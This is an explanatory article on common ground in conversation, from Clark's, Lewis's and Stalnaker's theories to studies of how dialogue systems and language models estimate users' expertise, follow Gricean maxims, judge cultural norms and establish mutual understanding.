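# Common ground between people and AI systems: what a dialogue partner must keep track of

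## What is common ground?

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs, assumptions and goals that each partner in a conversation relies on, and takes the other to be relying on, when they speak and act. Two strangers who remark on the rain rely on a shared language and on weather both can see, while two colleagues finishing a report also rely on months of earlier talk. The idea comes from philosophy and from pragmatics, the study of language in use. Builders of dialogue systems have since taken it up because a program that gives directions or helps with a repair also acts on assumptions about what its user regards as settled, and those assumptions may be wrong.

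The psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, illustrates the idea with two people in London, Ken and Maggy, who each expect to meet the other at the British Museum at noon. Their matching expectations are not enough to get them there. Suppose a friend has told each of them separately that the other will be at the museum, and neither knows that the friend has spoken to the other. At half past eleven it starts to pour. Ken would go out in the rain if he thought Maggy was expecting him, but as far as he knows, she isn't, so he stays in. Maggy reasons the same way. If they had agreed on the meeting face to face that morning, each would know that the other expected it, and Ken would either go or phone her.

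Writers on the subject distinguish shared knowledge from common knowledge. Knowledge is shared when each person in a group has it. It is common when everyone also knows that the others have it, knows that the others know this, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the difference with emails. Betty can write to Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, or send one message to both. The two men learn the same fact either way, but only the joint message makes it common ground between them.

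An old puzzle, set at a barbecue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), shows how much the difference can matter. Two of the diners have sauce on their faces. Everyone can see every face except their own, so everyone already knows that at least one person is messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and promises to keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both messy diners reach for a napkin at the second. Each has reasoned that if their own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring. They could not have reasoned this way before the announcement, because each knew that somebody was messy but did not know that the other knew it.

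### From Schelling to Clark

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the problem through games in which two players win only if they make the same choice without consulting each other. In one, each player names heads or tails. In another, two strangers have to meet in New York with no agreed time or place. Schelling told the Richmond Fed (2005) that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communication. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students chose the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) calls such an answer a focal point. A focal point works because each player expects the other to expect it.

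The philosopher David Lewis used this mutual expectation to define common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). In his account, an agreement to meet gives both people a basis for taking the time and place to be common knowledge. Language works in the same way. English speakers can call a dog a "dog" because each expects the others to keep doing so. Lewis later thought "common knowledge" was an unfortunate name, because people can take something for granted together and be wrong.

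The phrase "common ground" goes back to lectures that the philosopher Paul Grice gave in 1967. Robert Stalnaker, also a philosopher, built it into the theory of conversation in 1978. On his account, speakers presuppose what they take to be common ground, and every utterance updates the common ground. Stalnaker modelled it as the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, that the partners have not yet ruled out. If Betty tells Barney that the afternoon will be warm enough to swim, and Barney accepts this, the worlds with a cold afternoon drop out of the set.

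That model did not specify what attitude people must have towards the things in the set. Belief, the obvious candidate, is slightly too strong, as Stalnaker (2002) shows in *Common Ground* with an example set at a cocktail party. Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob can see that the glass holds Perrier, but he knows whom she means, and correcting her would only interrupt, so he lets it pass. For the rest of the conversation the man is "the man with the martini", though Bob does not believe he has one. Stalnaker therefore defines common ground in terms of acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose of the conversation. Something is common ground when all members of the group accept it, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on.

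Clark extended the notion of common ground from talk to anything people do together, such as playing tennis. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) compares three definitions that look equivalent and asks which could describe something in a person's head.

### Three definitions

Let *p* stand for "Ken and Maggy expect to meet at the British Museum at noon", and let "having information" cover knowing, believing, assuming and seeing.

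The best-known definition is an endless series. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had already written out a version of it in the early twentieth century. On this definition *p* is common ground for Ken and Maggy if and only if:

1. Ken and Maggy both have the information that *p*;
2. both also have the information that line 1 is true;
3. both also have the information that line 2 is true;

and so on for ever.

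The second definition comes from Lewis and adds a basis, *b*, which in this case is the conversation in which Ken and Maggy made their plan. Here *p* is common ground if and only if:

1. they each have information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to each of them that they each have information that *b* holds;
3. *b* indicates to each of them that *p*.

Here, *b* indicates *p* to Ken if having reason to believe *b* gives him reason to believe *p*. These three lines are enough to generate the whole series. Ken knows the conversation took place, and from it he concludes that they both expect to meet. He also concludes that Maggy knows it took place. If he can assume that she has similar background information and reasons much as he does, he can conclude that she too has concluded that they both expect to meet, that she has concluded that he has concluded this, and so on indefinitely. Lewis said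 that the argument needs this assumption. He also warned that the series is a chain of implications that nobody works through step by step.

The third definition is the shortest, because it refers to itself:

- (x) Ken and Maggy each have information that *p* and that x.

The final "x" refers to the whole statement, much as "This sentence contains five words" refers to itself. Traditional logic forbids self-reference because it leads to paradoxes such as the liar paradox, which is probably why many theorists avoided this version. Clark considers this worry outdated because logicians have built systems that handle self-reference without paradox.

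### What a mind or a program could store

Nobody can hold an infinite list in mind, so some theorists cut the series off after three or four levels. Clark responds by counting the statements that remain. The first level has one statement for Ken and one for Maggy. The second has four, because each of them has information about both of them. With *n* people, the first four levels contain *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + *n*⁴ statements.

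| People | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 120 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 340 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,110 |

These totals are for a single fact. A guide with nine tourists would need 11,110 statements to keep track of when the bus leaves.

The count is somewhat inflated because it includes statements such as "Ken has information that Ken has information that *p*", which are presumably true whenever Ken has information that *p*. Without those, a pair needs only eight statements for four levels, which is not absurd, although a group of ten still needs 8,200. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on common ground raises a more basic objection, that nobody has to check the levels one by one because one sentence ("everyone believes it at level *n*, for every *n*") covers them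 all. On this view, the real difficulty is whether anyone has infinitely many separate beliefs for that sentence to describe. The answer depends on what beliefs are, which philosophers have not settled.

So the count is evidence only against the idea that a mind stores the levels as separate items. It does not help us choose between the shared-basis and self-referring definitions, because both are short. Clark uses an example to choose between them. A father and son both believe that the father will be home at six, and each believes that they both believe it. The father thinks so because of a note he left, which the son never read. The son thinks so because of a note he left, which the father never got. The self-referring definition counts this as common ground, even though neither of them is justified in relying on it. The shared-basis definition excludes it, because there is no single event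 that both can point to.

A program has, if anything, more reason to record the basis for its common ground. A list of facts that both parties accept doesn't show whether they agreed on those facts aloud or merely happen to hold the same opinions. The encyclopedia entry makes this objection to the possible-worlds model, and it applies equally to a database. Tagging each fact as "common", which is roughly what the self-referring version does, would mark the difference but give the program no way to check the tag or withdraw it. The program could do both if it recorded who was present, what somebody said or showed, and what sign the others gave of having noticed. If it turns out that Maggy had her headphones on when Ken proposed noon, the program can then remove the meeting from the common ground, even if both of them still mean to go. Bases also differ in strength. When Clark and his son look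 at a conch shell together on a beach, the scene gives them excellent evidence that there is a shell between them but very poor evidence that it is six years old.

These arguments work by elimination, from what finite minds cannot do and what would justify a belief, and do not measure what people actually store. In the 1996 chapter, Clark nevertheless proposes the shared basis as the basic representation, from which the self-referring one can be inferred but not the reverse. Clark's 2025 article is more cautious and calls the shared basis "not implausible" as a mental representation. The proposal also fits Lewis's view that the endless series describes what people have *reason* to believe, while their actual beliefs follow it for only a few steps. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adopts Clark's shared-basis definition and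 treats common ground as the basis from which people infer a shortened version of the series.

Only an all-knowing observer could state what is common ground between two people. The two people themselves, like any participant that has to track common ground, can only act on their beliefs about it. In another version of the beach scene, the father takes it as agreed that they are looking at a snail shell, while the son takes it as agreed that it is a conch. Neither notices the mismatch until the father later asks what his son thought of the snail shell and the son answers, "What snail shell?" Until then the father was acting on false common ground, something he treated as agreed but his son had never accepted.

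### Communal and personal common ground

Clark sorts the bases that people rely on for common ground into two types. One is communal common ground, which people can assume they share because they belong to the same community. Two paediatricians who have just met at a party can take a great deal of medicine for granted once they learn each other's profession. Communities in this broad sense include speakers of a language, residents of a city, members of a profession, baseball fans and thirty-year-olds, and everyone belongs to many of them at once.

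Two people gain more common ground from a community when both belong to it. If Ann is an eye doctor from New Zealand and her new acquaintance is neither, they can mutually assume that Ann knows who her prime minister is and how the eye works, but not that her acquaintance does. If both turn out to love classical music, each can mention Mozart or a minor key without explanation.

People quickly pick up evidence of which communities someone belongs to, and adjust to it. In one of the experiments that Clark's 1996 chapter reports, a Harvard student stopped pedestrians in Boston and asked the way to a nearby department store. When he asked in a local accent, they gave brief directions. When he added that he was from out of town, the directions were longer and mentioned more landmarks. Asking in a rural Missouri accent had the same effect, even when he didn't say he was from out of town. In another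 experiment, by Ellen Isaacs and Clark, one person told another how to arrange sixteen postcards of New York landmarks. Some participants were New Yorkers and some were not, and nobody had told them who was which. After two postcards, they could tell with 85 per cent accuracy. A New Yorker would say "Citicorp Center", while an outsider would describe the picture.

Personal common ground is what particular people share because they experienced or discussed it together. It distinguishes friends from strangers. A spy might learn everything about Ann that her friend Ben knows and still not be her friend, because none of it would be common ground between Ann and the spy. Clark ties communal and personal common ground to different kinds of memory. Communal common ground draws on general knowledge, which he likens to an encyclopedia with a chapter for each community. Personal common ground needs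 something more like a diary, whose entries record the diarist, the other person and what they saw or said together. Even "over there" depends on diary-like memory, because the phrase means nothing without the particular moment and the speaker's pointing gesture.

The two types also build on each other. If Ann says "I'm from New Zealand", her remark becomes personal common ground and also adds to the communal common ground she shares with her listener. Her listener can understand the remark only because both people already speak English.

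### Two meanings of "grounding"

The literature on AI uses the word "grounding" in two senses. In Clark's sense, grounding is the work partners do, through nods, questions and corrections, to establish that something one of them said has been understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Symbol grounding means linking words to things in the world, an image or a database. A model that receives a street photograph and the word "museum" and marks the right building has done symbol grounding. Grounding in Clark's sense would require the user and the model to establish that they are both talking about that building, which a system could do badly even if it does symbol grounding well.

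*Building Common Ground in Dialogue* (Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann, 2025) notes that researchers in language technology mostly use "grounding" to mean symbol grounding, while those in cognitive science and the theory of dialogue mostly use it in Clark's sense. Below, "grounding" on its own always has Clark's sense.

### Four components

Definitions of common ground do not say what is in it. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), a survey of how computational models handle language in context, names four key elements. Ken and Maggy's meeting supplies an everyday example of each:

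- Common knowledge: both know that the British Museum is in London, so neither needs to name the city.
- Social norms: both expect a person who is running late to send a message.
- Joint goals: they want to see an exhibition together, so if Maggy learns that it has closed she should tell Ken, even if she would enjoy the walk anyway.
- Discourse context: when Ken says "I'll see you there", Maggy understands "there" because one of them has just mentioned the museum.

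"Common knowledge" has two meanings. It is the name of one of the four components, the background facts that partners bring with them. It is also a technical term for how partners hold any of the four components. A norm or a goal, for example, is common ground only if each partner assumes the other is relying on it too.

Researchers also group common ground in other ways. *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) uses Clark's grouping and includes personal common ground, the joint activity people are engaged in, and communal common ground. The communal part is divided into human nature (everyone has the same senses), the vocabularies of particular communities, and cultural facts, norms and procedures. The survey by Anikina and colleagues, which began with 448 papers on dialogue, classifies the field by modality, scope and type. Modality is the channel, such as text or images. Scope is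 the kind of knowledge: common sense, a specialist domain, or the context of the conversation. Type separates static grounding, in which a system links words to fixed outside data, from dynamic grounding, in which user and system build common ground through clarification and negotiation.

The survey's scopes overlap with two of the four components. Common sense and domain knowledge fall under common knowledge, and contextual knowledge includes discourse context along with the user's location, company, activity and mood. The survey has no separate scope for norms and goals. The two schemes probably differ because they serve different purposes. The survey classifies what researchers connect their systems to, while the four components describe what a conversation partner has to keep track of, so they are a better guide to what a dialogue system might get wrong. The survey's static type also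 fits poorly with Clark's definition. A knowledge base that only the system can read is the system's private information, however accurate, until the user has some reason to think that both of them are relying on it.

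## What can be taken for granted before anyone speaks?

Two strangers who start talking have no shared past, but each can assume the other has some of the same background knowledge. They also have expectations about how people in their situation speak and behave. These are common knowledge and social norms, the two components of common ground that partners bring to a conversation. A dialogue system needs some estimate of both before its first reply.

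### Guessing what a stranger knows

People infer what a stranger knows from the communities the stranger seems to belong to, and Clark describes several ways they do it. One is through a friend's introduction. If Ken tells Julia that Desmond is from Singapore and loves skiing as much as she does, she can start by asking him where he skis. People also ask probing questions. In London, Ken might ask a passer-by "Are you from around here?" and ask for directions only if the answer is yes. Accent, age and clothing are evidence too, so Desmond might take Julia for a North American skier of about thirty before she has said much. People also discover shared interests by luck. Clark once noticed a book of Mozart sonatas on a new colleague's piano and mentioned having played some of them, and the conversation became lively.

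Some of these methods produce common ground more directly than others. Julia and Desmond both hear Ken's introduction, and each sees the other hear it, so they can rely on it at once. Desmond's conclusion from Julia's jacket is his own guess, and she may not know he has made it. The sonatas were also only a private clue until Clark mentioned them.

Which words need explaining also depends on the communities people belong to. Clark uses the term "communal lexicon" for the words that members of a community can expect one another to know. Doctors expect other doctors to know "myocardial" and "infarction", and San Franciscans expect each other to know "Noe Valley" and "Crissy Field". A doctor who says "myocardial infarction" to a colleague will probably say "heart attack" to the patient's son, unless the son has mentioned that he is a nurse. An unexplained word can confuse the listener, while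 a needless explanation wastes time and may sound condescending.

### Can a model tell what its user knows?

A chatbot usually has to infer what a user knows from text alone. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which sets out a way to evaluate simulated users, lists several signs to look for, including technical terms, statements of expertise, corrections of the chatbot, and the presuppositions of questions. Someone who asks whether Americans receive Comirnaty more often than Spikevax presumably knows that both are vaccines, but not how many doses of each the country has given.

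In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025) tested how well models read such signs in 515 conversations with a shopping assistant. Each participant read a short story that described a need without naming a product, such as photographing birds in flight from uneven trails, and then chatted with the assistant to find a bicycle, laptop, digital camera, pair of running shoes or smartwatch that met it. Before the chat, participants rated their own expertise and took a test of 30 factual statements about the product. The bottom fifth of scorers counted as novices and the top fifth as experts. Two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, then read the transcripts and assigned each person to one of three levels of expertise.

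Under various prompts, the models were right between 21 and 49 per cent of the time. Two smaller models that the researchers trained on some of the conversations reached 52 per cent. A program that always answered "intermediate" would probably have done about as well, because the intermediate group was the largest, with up to three-fifths of participants.

The problem may lie as much in the transcripts as in the models. Experts used words like "autofocus" and "gravel" where novices used "comfort" and "good", and they named 9.0 technical features per conversation against the novices' 6.8. But this was mostly because experts said more. They also more often described how they meant to use the product, so technical features made up 63 per cent of the two kinds of phrase combined for experts and 60 per cent for novices.

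Asking people to rate their own expertise is not a simple solution. In a study by Kostric and colleagues, self-ratings correlated only weakly with test scores, and self-described novices found the right product more often (44 per cent) than self-described experts (36 per cent). When people were grouped by test score instead, experts did better than novices (40 per cent to 36), and the researchers therefore treated the test as the true measure of expertise. But the gap was small, so the test did not predict success strongly either.

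More text does not seem to solve the problem. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27,188 messages that staff at one company had written on Slack, a chat service, over seven years. Each model picked out skill terms from a person's messages and estimated whether the person knew them. Without seeing these estimates, 27 of the staff rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100. The average error ranged from 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 for GPT-4o. For rough comparison, answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points if the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, which they probably were not. Estimates were poor for people who had written very little, but they were no better for people with thousands of messages than for people with a few hundred. Watanabe and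 Ishimaru suggest that many messages are acknowledgements and small talk, and that people never write down much of what they know. The study also relied on the staff's own ratings to measure what they knew, and the shopping study gives some reason to distrust such ratings.

Models may tend to overestimate what people know. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared models with chemistry students who had talked through their reasoning while solving problems, and found that the models consistently overestimated how often the students would get a step right. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) offers an explanation, the "curse of knowledge", which is the difficulty of imagining not knowing something you know. In one set of exam questions, more than 90 per cent of the 21 models tested could easily solve 70 per cent of the questions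 that people found hardest. In a set on logical reasoning, that share of the hardest questions was 32 per cent. Both studies concern students and exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about chat users. Still, a model that finds nearly everything easy can learn little from its own performance about which steps need explaining.

### Asking instead of guessing

One remedy is to ask users what they know. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, first had GPT-4o judge a user's level of expertise five times from the same single question, using several prompting methods. Its answer often changed between runs or was "unknown". This is understandable, since a novice and an expert can ask the same question, and anyone can paste in jargon from the web. Cao and Huang then built a system that asks about the user's knowledge before it answers. With 1.2 questions on average, it judged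 the level almost three times as accurately. The users in this test were language models, each with part of the relevant knowledge hidden to match the level it was playing. Real people misjudge what they know and lose patience, so the gain would probably be smaller with them.

Another remedy is to remember what the person knew before. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, recorded 1,270 questions that 40 students typed to a chatbot about chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise on each question on a five-level scale from novice to expert. GPT-4.1 then predicted each rating from the question's wording and typing rhythm, with ten of the same student's earlier questions and ratings as examples. Its predictions were off by 0.40 of a level on average, compared with 1.16 for the best competing method.

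That comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because students had rated themselves novices on 651 of the questions. By the study's own counts, answering "novice" every time would have given an error of about 0.95, lower than any competing method's. The wording alone, with the ten earlier examples, gave an error of 0.49. So typing rhythm helped a little, and most of the accuracy probably came from the student's own earlier ratings. Users do seem to benefit when a chatbot takes their level into account. When it wrote its answers for the level a student had reported, satisfaction rose from 3.71 to 4.36 on a five-point scale.

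A correct guess from typing rhythm is still not common ground. If a system silently decides that someone is an expert and stops explaining its terms, the user can't tell whether it has made an assumption about them or is just terse, so they have no stated assumption to correct. When the system asks and the user answers, both have the answer in front of them, as Julia and Desmond both have Ken's introduction. This is a reason to ask even when guessing would be nearly as accurate.

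A system that knows a reader's level of education still has to write for that level. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to explain things like why the sky is blue to people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Human raters assigned 50 per cent of its explanations to the intended level, compared with 79 per cent of explanations the researchers had picked from the web. Most of GPT-4's explanations were at high-school level. Newer models may well do better.

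### Conventions of talk

Some social norms apply in almost any conversation. One is turn-taking, in which people mostly speak one at a time and a question passes the turn to the person asked. If Ken phones Maggy, asks "Are you still coming?" and hears nothing for three seconds, he will suspect bad news or a poor connection. The silence is meaningful only because his question called for an answer.

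In the 1967 lectures that gave "common ground" its start, Grice proposed that people treat conversation as a cooperative enterprise and therefore expect one another to observe four maxims:

- Quantity: say as much as the purpose requires, and no more. If Maggy asks Ken where in the museum he is waiting, "inside" is too little.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for. Ken should not tell her that the museum is open late if he is only guessing.
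- Relation: be relevant. If she asks when the exhibition closes, he should not reply with the history of the building.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. "Meet me at the entrance" is a poor instruction if there are two entrances.

People break these maxims constantly. They matter for common ground because listeners assume that speakers are trying to keep to them, and so hear more than the words say. In one of Grice's examples, a motorist standing beside a stationary car says that he has run out of petrol. A passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The motorist can reason as follows:

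1. The words say only that there is a garage nearby.
2. That would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed or had no petrol.
3. Nothing suggests that the passer-by has stopped trying to help.
4. So the passer-by thinks the garage is open and sells petrol, and expects the motorist to work this out.

Grice called such an unstated message an implicature. It isn't part of what the sentence means, because the passer-by could add "but it closes at six" without contradiction. A speaker can also create an implicature by openly breaking a maxim. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job in a letter that mentions only good English and regular attendance. The teacher obviously knows more, so the reader concludes that the teacher had nothing good to say about the student's philosophy.

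What the partners assume they are doing together also limits which implications they can draw, as *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* points out. For example, if an estate agent tells a house-hunter "There is a garage round the corner", the remark may be about where to park.

### Giving an agent Grice's maxims

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, tried out the maxims on an agent that had to act on unclear instructions. The setting was a grid game in which a person wants a gem that may lie behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of its own colour. The person gives instructions, and the agent, which runs on GPT-4, either carries them out or asks for clarification. Saad and colleagues used 25 grids and 55 instructions. Twenty instructions were clear, and the other 35 fell short in ways that match the maxims:

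| Fault in the instruction | Maxim | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Quantity | asks for one blue key when the task needs two | 5 |
| Invalid | Quality | asks for a blue key when there is none | 11 |
| Irrelevant | Relation | "Can you dance?" | 6 |
| Ambiguous | Manner | "unlock a red door" when two look the same | 13 |

The study compared two versions of the agent. Both had the same model, a description of the grid in two formats, general advice on working out what the person wants, and 14 worked examples. Only one version also had the maxims. It had to name the maxim an instruction broke, if any, and then infer the missing detail or ask.

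The version with the maxims chose the right actions 95.27 per cent of the time, compared with 74.73 per cent for the version without them. Its replies were also shorter, averaging 228 characters instead of 401. When asked "Can you pass me the red keys?" on a grid with three red keys and two red doors in the way, it fetched two keys, while the version without the maxims handed over one. Its main fault was treating clear instructions as incomplete, which it did with three of the 20.

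The gain is large, and a statistical test suggests it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear that the maxims caused it. The better version had to check each instruction for faults before acting, and a checklist not based on them might have helped as much. The first author also scored all the replies, and "relevance" and "clarity" leave room for judgement. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might need the reminder less. The experiment does support the narrower but useful claim that an agent interprets vague instructions better when it has to ask what a cooperative speaker who wants the gem would have meant.

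### Duties that come with a role

Other norms apply to people because of their role. When a tutor asks "What is seven times eight?", the pupil understands that the tutor already knows and wants to see whether the pupil does. A friend who asks the same question while filling in an order form wants help. To tell the two questions apart, the pupil needs to know what tutors do.

A nurse's assistant has duties that a patient can take for granted. A patient who tells the assistant "I didn't take my tablets last night" can expect the nurse to hear about it without having to add "please pass this on". The patient couldn't expect that after telling a visitor. If the patient asks the assistant for a stronger painkiller, both understand that the assistant will take the request to someone who is allowed to prescribe one.

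Roles also limit what people expect. *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* gives the example of a customer who might ask a travel agent about the cost, insurance and sights of a trip to Egypt but would not expect help choosing a souvenir. Such knowledge is communal common ground, like the procedures people follow in restaurants, supermarkets and schools. A general-purpose chatbot has no such role, and the paper notes that when ChatGPT was new, its users found out what it was for only by using it. A system in the role of tutor or nurse's assistant has an easier start, provided that it does what people expect of that role. If a ward robot doesn't pass on what patients tell it, a patient who mentions missed tablets to it may wrongly believe that the nurse knows.

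### Are norms information?

One reasonable objection to counting norms as common ground is that common ground is made up of information, and a norm is a rule of conduct. "Be relevant" is neither true nor false, so nobody can believe it, let alone believe that others do.

A conversational rule may not itself be information, but the fact that both partners expect each other to follow it is, and interpretation depends on that fact. Suppose a dinner guest has a rule of never criticising the food. He is served fish and potatoes and says, "The potatoes were lovely." If the host does not know about the rule, this is a compliment. If she does know, she may wonder whether he disliked the fish. If he also knows that she knows, he can use the sentence to tell her that the fish was bad. The rule is the same in all three cases, but the message changes with who knows about it. Lewis's conventions, such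 as calling a dog a "dog", work in the same way.

Some norms apply even when they are not common ground. A nurse's assistant has to report missed tablets even if the patient has never heard of the rule. A system therefore has to know both what its role requires and what its partner expects of it. If it knows only the first, it may behave well and still be misunderstood.

### Norms that vary between cultures

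Partners from different cultures can each follow a norm correctly and still misunderstand each other. If a host comes from a place where guests politely refuse the first offer of tea, and the guest comes from a place where "no, thank you" means no, the host may keep offering and the guest may feel pestered. A system that advises or serves people in many countries can make the same mistake on a larger scale. *Cultural Compass* (2026) separates norms that hold only between people, such as dining etiquette, from those that also apply when a person talks to an AI system, such as conversational style. But a system still has to know about dining etiquette if a user asks why a host seemed offended.

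The broadest recent test of such knowledge is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). It compares models' estimates with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who answered in local languages in 2023 and 2024. They rated the appropriateness of 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, kissing or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations, repeating every question five times. They tested GPT-5 first, and before testing the other three they registered two of the patterns they expected to find again.

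| Model | Differences between societies, as a share of those in the survey | Average correlation with the survey across societies | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The models made societies look too much alike, because their estimates varied less than half as much from society to society as the real ratings did (first column of figures). The correlations measure how well the models identified which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

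The models judged differences between societies much better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. They generally did better the more often respondents had named vulgarity as the problem with a behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from, but they treat this as provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. If they are right, models are weakest on unremarkable behaviour, which people rarely write about and are most likely to take for granted.

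Errors were smaller for more developed countries, but most of that pattern, and sometimes all of it, disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's ratings were and how widely they ranged. Prompting in the local language, tested for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, raised the correlations modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12, and the models still underestimated the differences. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful comparison because people there had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between them, whether prompted in English or in Arabic.

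The survey's samples were not representative, and on average 70 per cent of respondents were students, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Students' answers matched those of the full samples almost exactly, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. The survey's figures on values such as belief in God also agreed well with those from representative surveys. Earlier work by the same group found that models estimate everyday norms in the United States better than most Americans do. Models have trouble with how norms differ from one society to another, at least those released up to early 2026.

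Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios with no society named. Three of the four models gave answers closest to their own answers for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. The answers were not especially close to those Americans gave in the survey. A user who never mentions where they live is therefore likely to get advice based on the model's own idea of American manners, with no sign of this in the conversation.

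## How does something said become shared?

Partners start with some common ground and add to it by talking, but saying something is not enough to make it shared. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not have been listening. He may have heard "She's sleeping", or thought that Ann meant Diane, or concluded that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob would then carry on with different ideas of what they share, and later remarks that rely on those ideas could add to the misunderstanding.

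In *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), Clark and Schaefer argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding as well as signs of trouble. Some theories of conversation at the time assumed that a remark becomes common ground as soon as the speaker makes it. Others assumed that it does so unless there is a sign of trouble. The second assumption is more reasonable, but a listener who has misunderstood often gives no sign of trouble because he doesn't know there is any.

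### Presentation and acceptance

In Clark and Schaefer's account, adding something to common ground takes both partners and happens in two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider and expects a sign of understanding. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives a sign and the speaker takes it as good enough.

Clark gives a recorded example in the 2025 article. Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling just before the last word. Nina pauses and says, "Have a car?" Roger says "Yeah", and she tells him they don't.

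Roger's first utterance, the presentation, has the form of a question, but he hasn't yet managed to ask it, because Nina isn't sure what he wants to know. Her query and his "yeah" belong to the acceptance phase, which ends when she begins her answer. Even then, Roger has to judge whether the answer fits. If she had said "On Tuesdays", he would have known something had gone wrong and tried again. So they can tell only afterwards when his question became common ground.

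For any part of what the speaker says, a listener can be in one of four states:

- State 0: the listener did not notice that the speaker said anything.
- State 1: the listener noticed, but did not hear the words correctly.
- State 2: the listener heard the words correctly, but did not understand what the speaker meant.
- State 3: the listener understood.

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) analyses the same exchange and places the listener in state 3 for most of the question and state 2 for the last phrase. Roger can tell from her query which part to clarify, so he can answer in one word. If she had said "Pardon?", he would have had to repeat the whole question.

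### Evidence of understanding

Clark and Schaefer list five main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. Suppose Maggy tells Ken that the museum's back entrance is closed and that he should come to the one on Great Russell Street. He could respond with:

1. Continued attention: he keeps looking at her and listening.
2. A relevant next contribution: "Then I'll walk from Tottenham Court Road."
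3. An acknowledgement: he nods or says "uh-huh".
4. A demonstration: "So the front, then."
5. A display: he repeats "Great Russell Street" word for word.

The order is open to question. "Uh-huh" ranks above a relevant reply, but Ken could say "uh-huh" without understanding Maggy, while his remark about the walk shows what he took her to mean. Clark and Brennan themselves call a relevant next turn "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence". A display can also mislead, since people can repeat words they don't understand. The best evidence seems to depend on what is likely to go wrong. Repeating the street name protects against mishearing, and a paraphrase or a fitting reply protects against misunderstanding.

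Clark and Schaefer argue that people expect each sign of understanding to need weaker evidence than the one before. If every sign needed an equally strong sign in return, no conversation would get past its first sentence. In one of their examples, one person gives a book's identification number, "F six two". The other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says thank you. The repetition needed only a "yes", and the "yes" needed only a move to the next topic. Clark and Schaefer found that such chains rarely go beyond two or three rounds.

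In a large collection of British conversations that researchers secretly taped in and around universities, people who asked a question followed the answer with an explicit response such as "m" 41 per cent of the time. The figure was 36 per cent face to face and 50 per cent on the telephone, probably because people can't see a nod on the telephone. Some remarks never became common ground. For example, when one speaker was describing a class of students, the listener asked the name of one of them. The speaker went on to describe the others, and the listener let the question drop.

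### Well enough for current purposes

Understanding is never perfect, so people need some standard for when to stop checking. Clark and Schaefer's grounding criterion is met when the partners mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. A listener can miss a director's name in a chat about a film without harm, but getting one digit of a telephone number wrong makes the whole number useless. In a study of British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. Partners can also set different standards. A father teaching his five-year-old a game may go on testing the boy's understanding long after the boy is satisfied.

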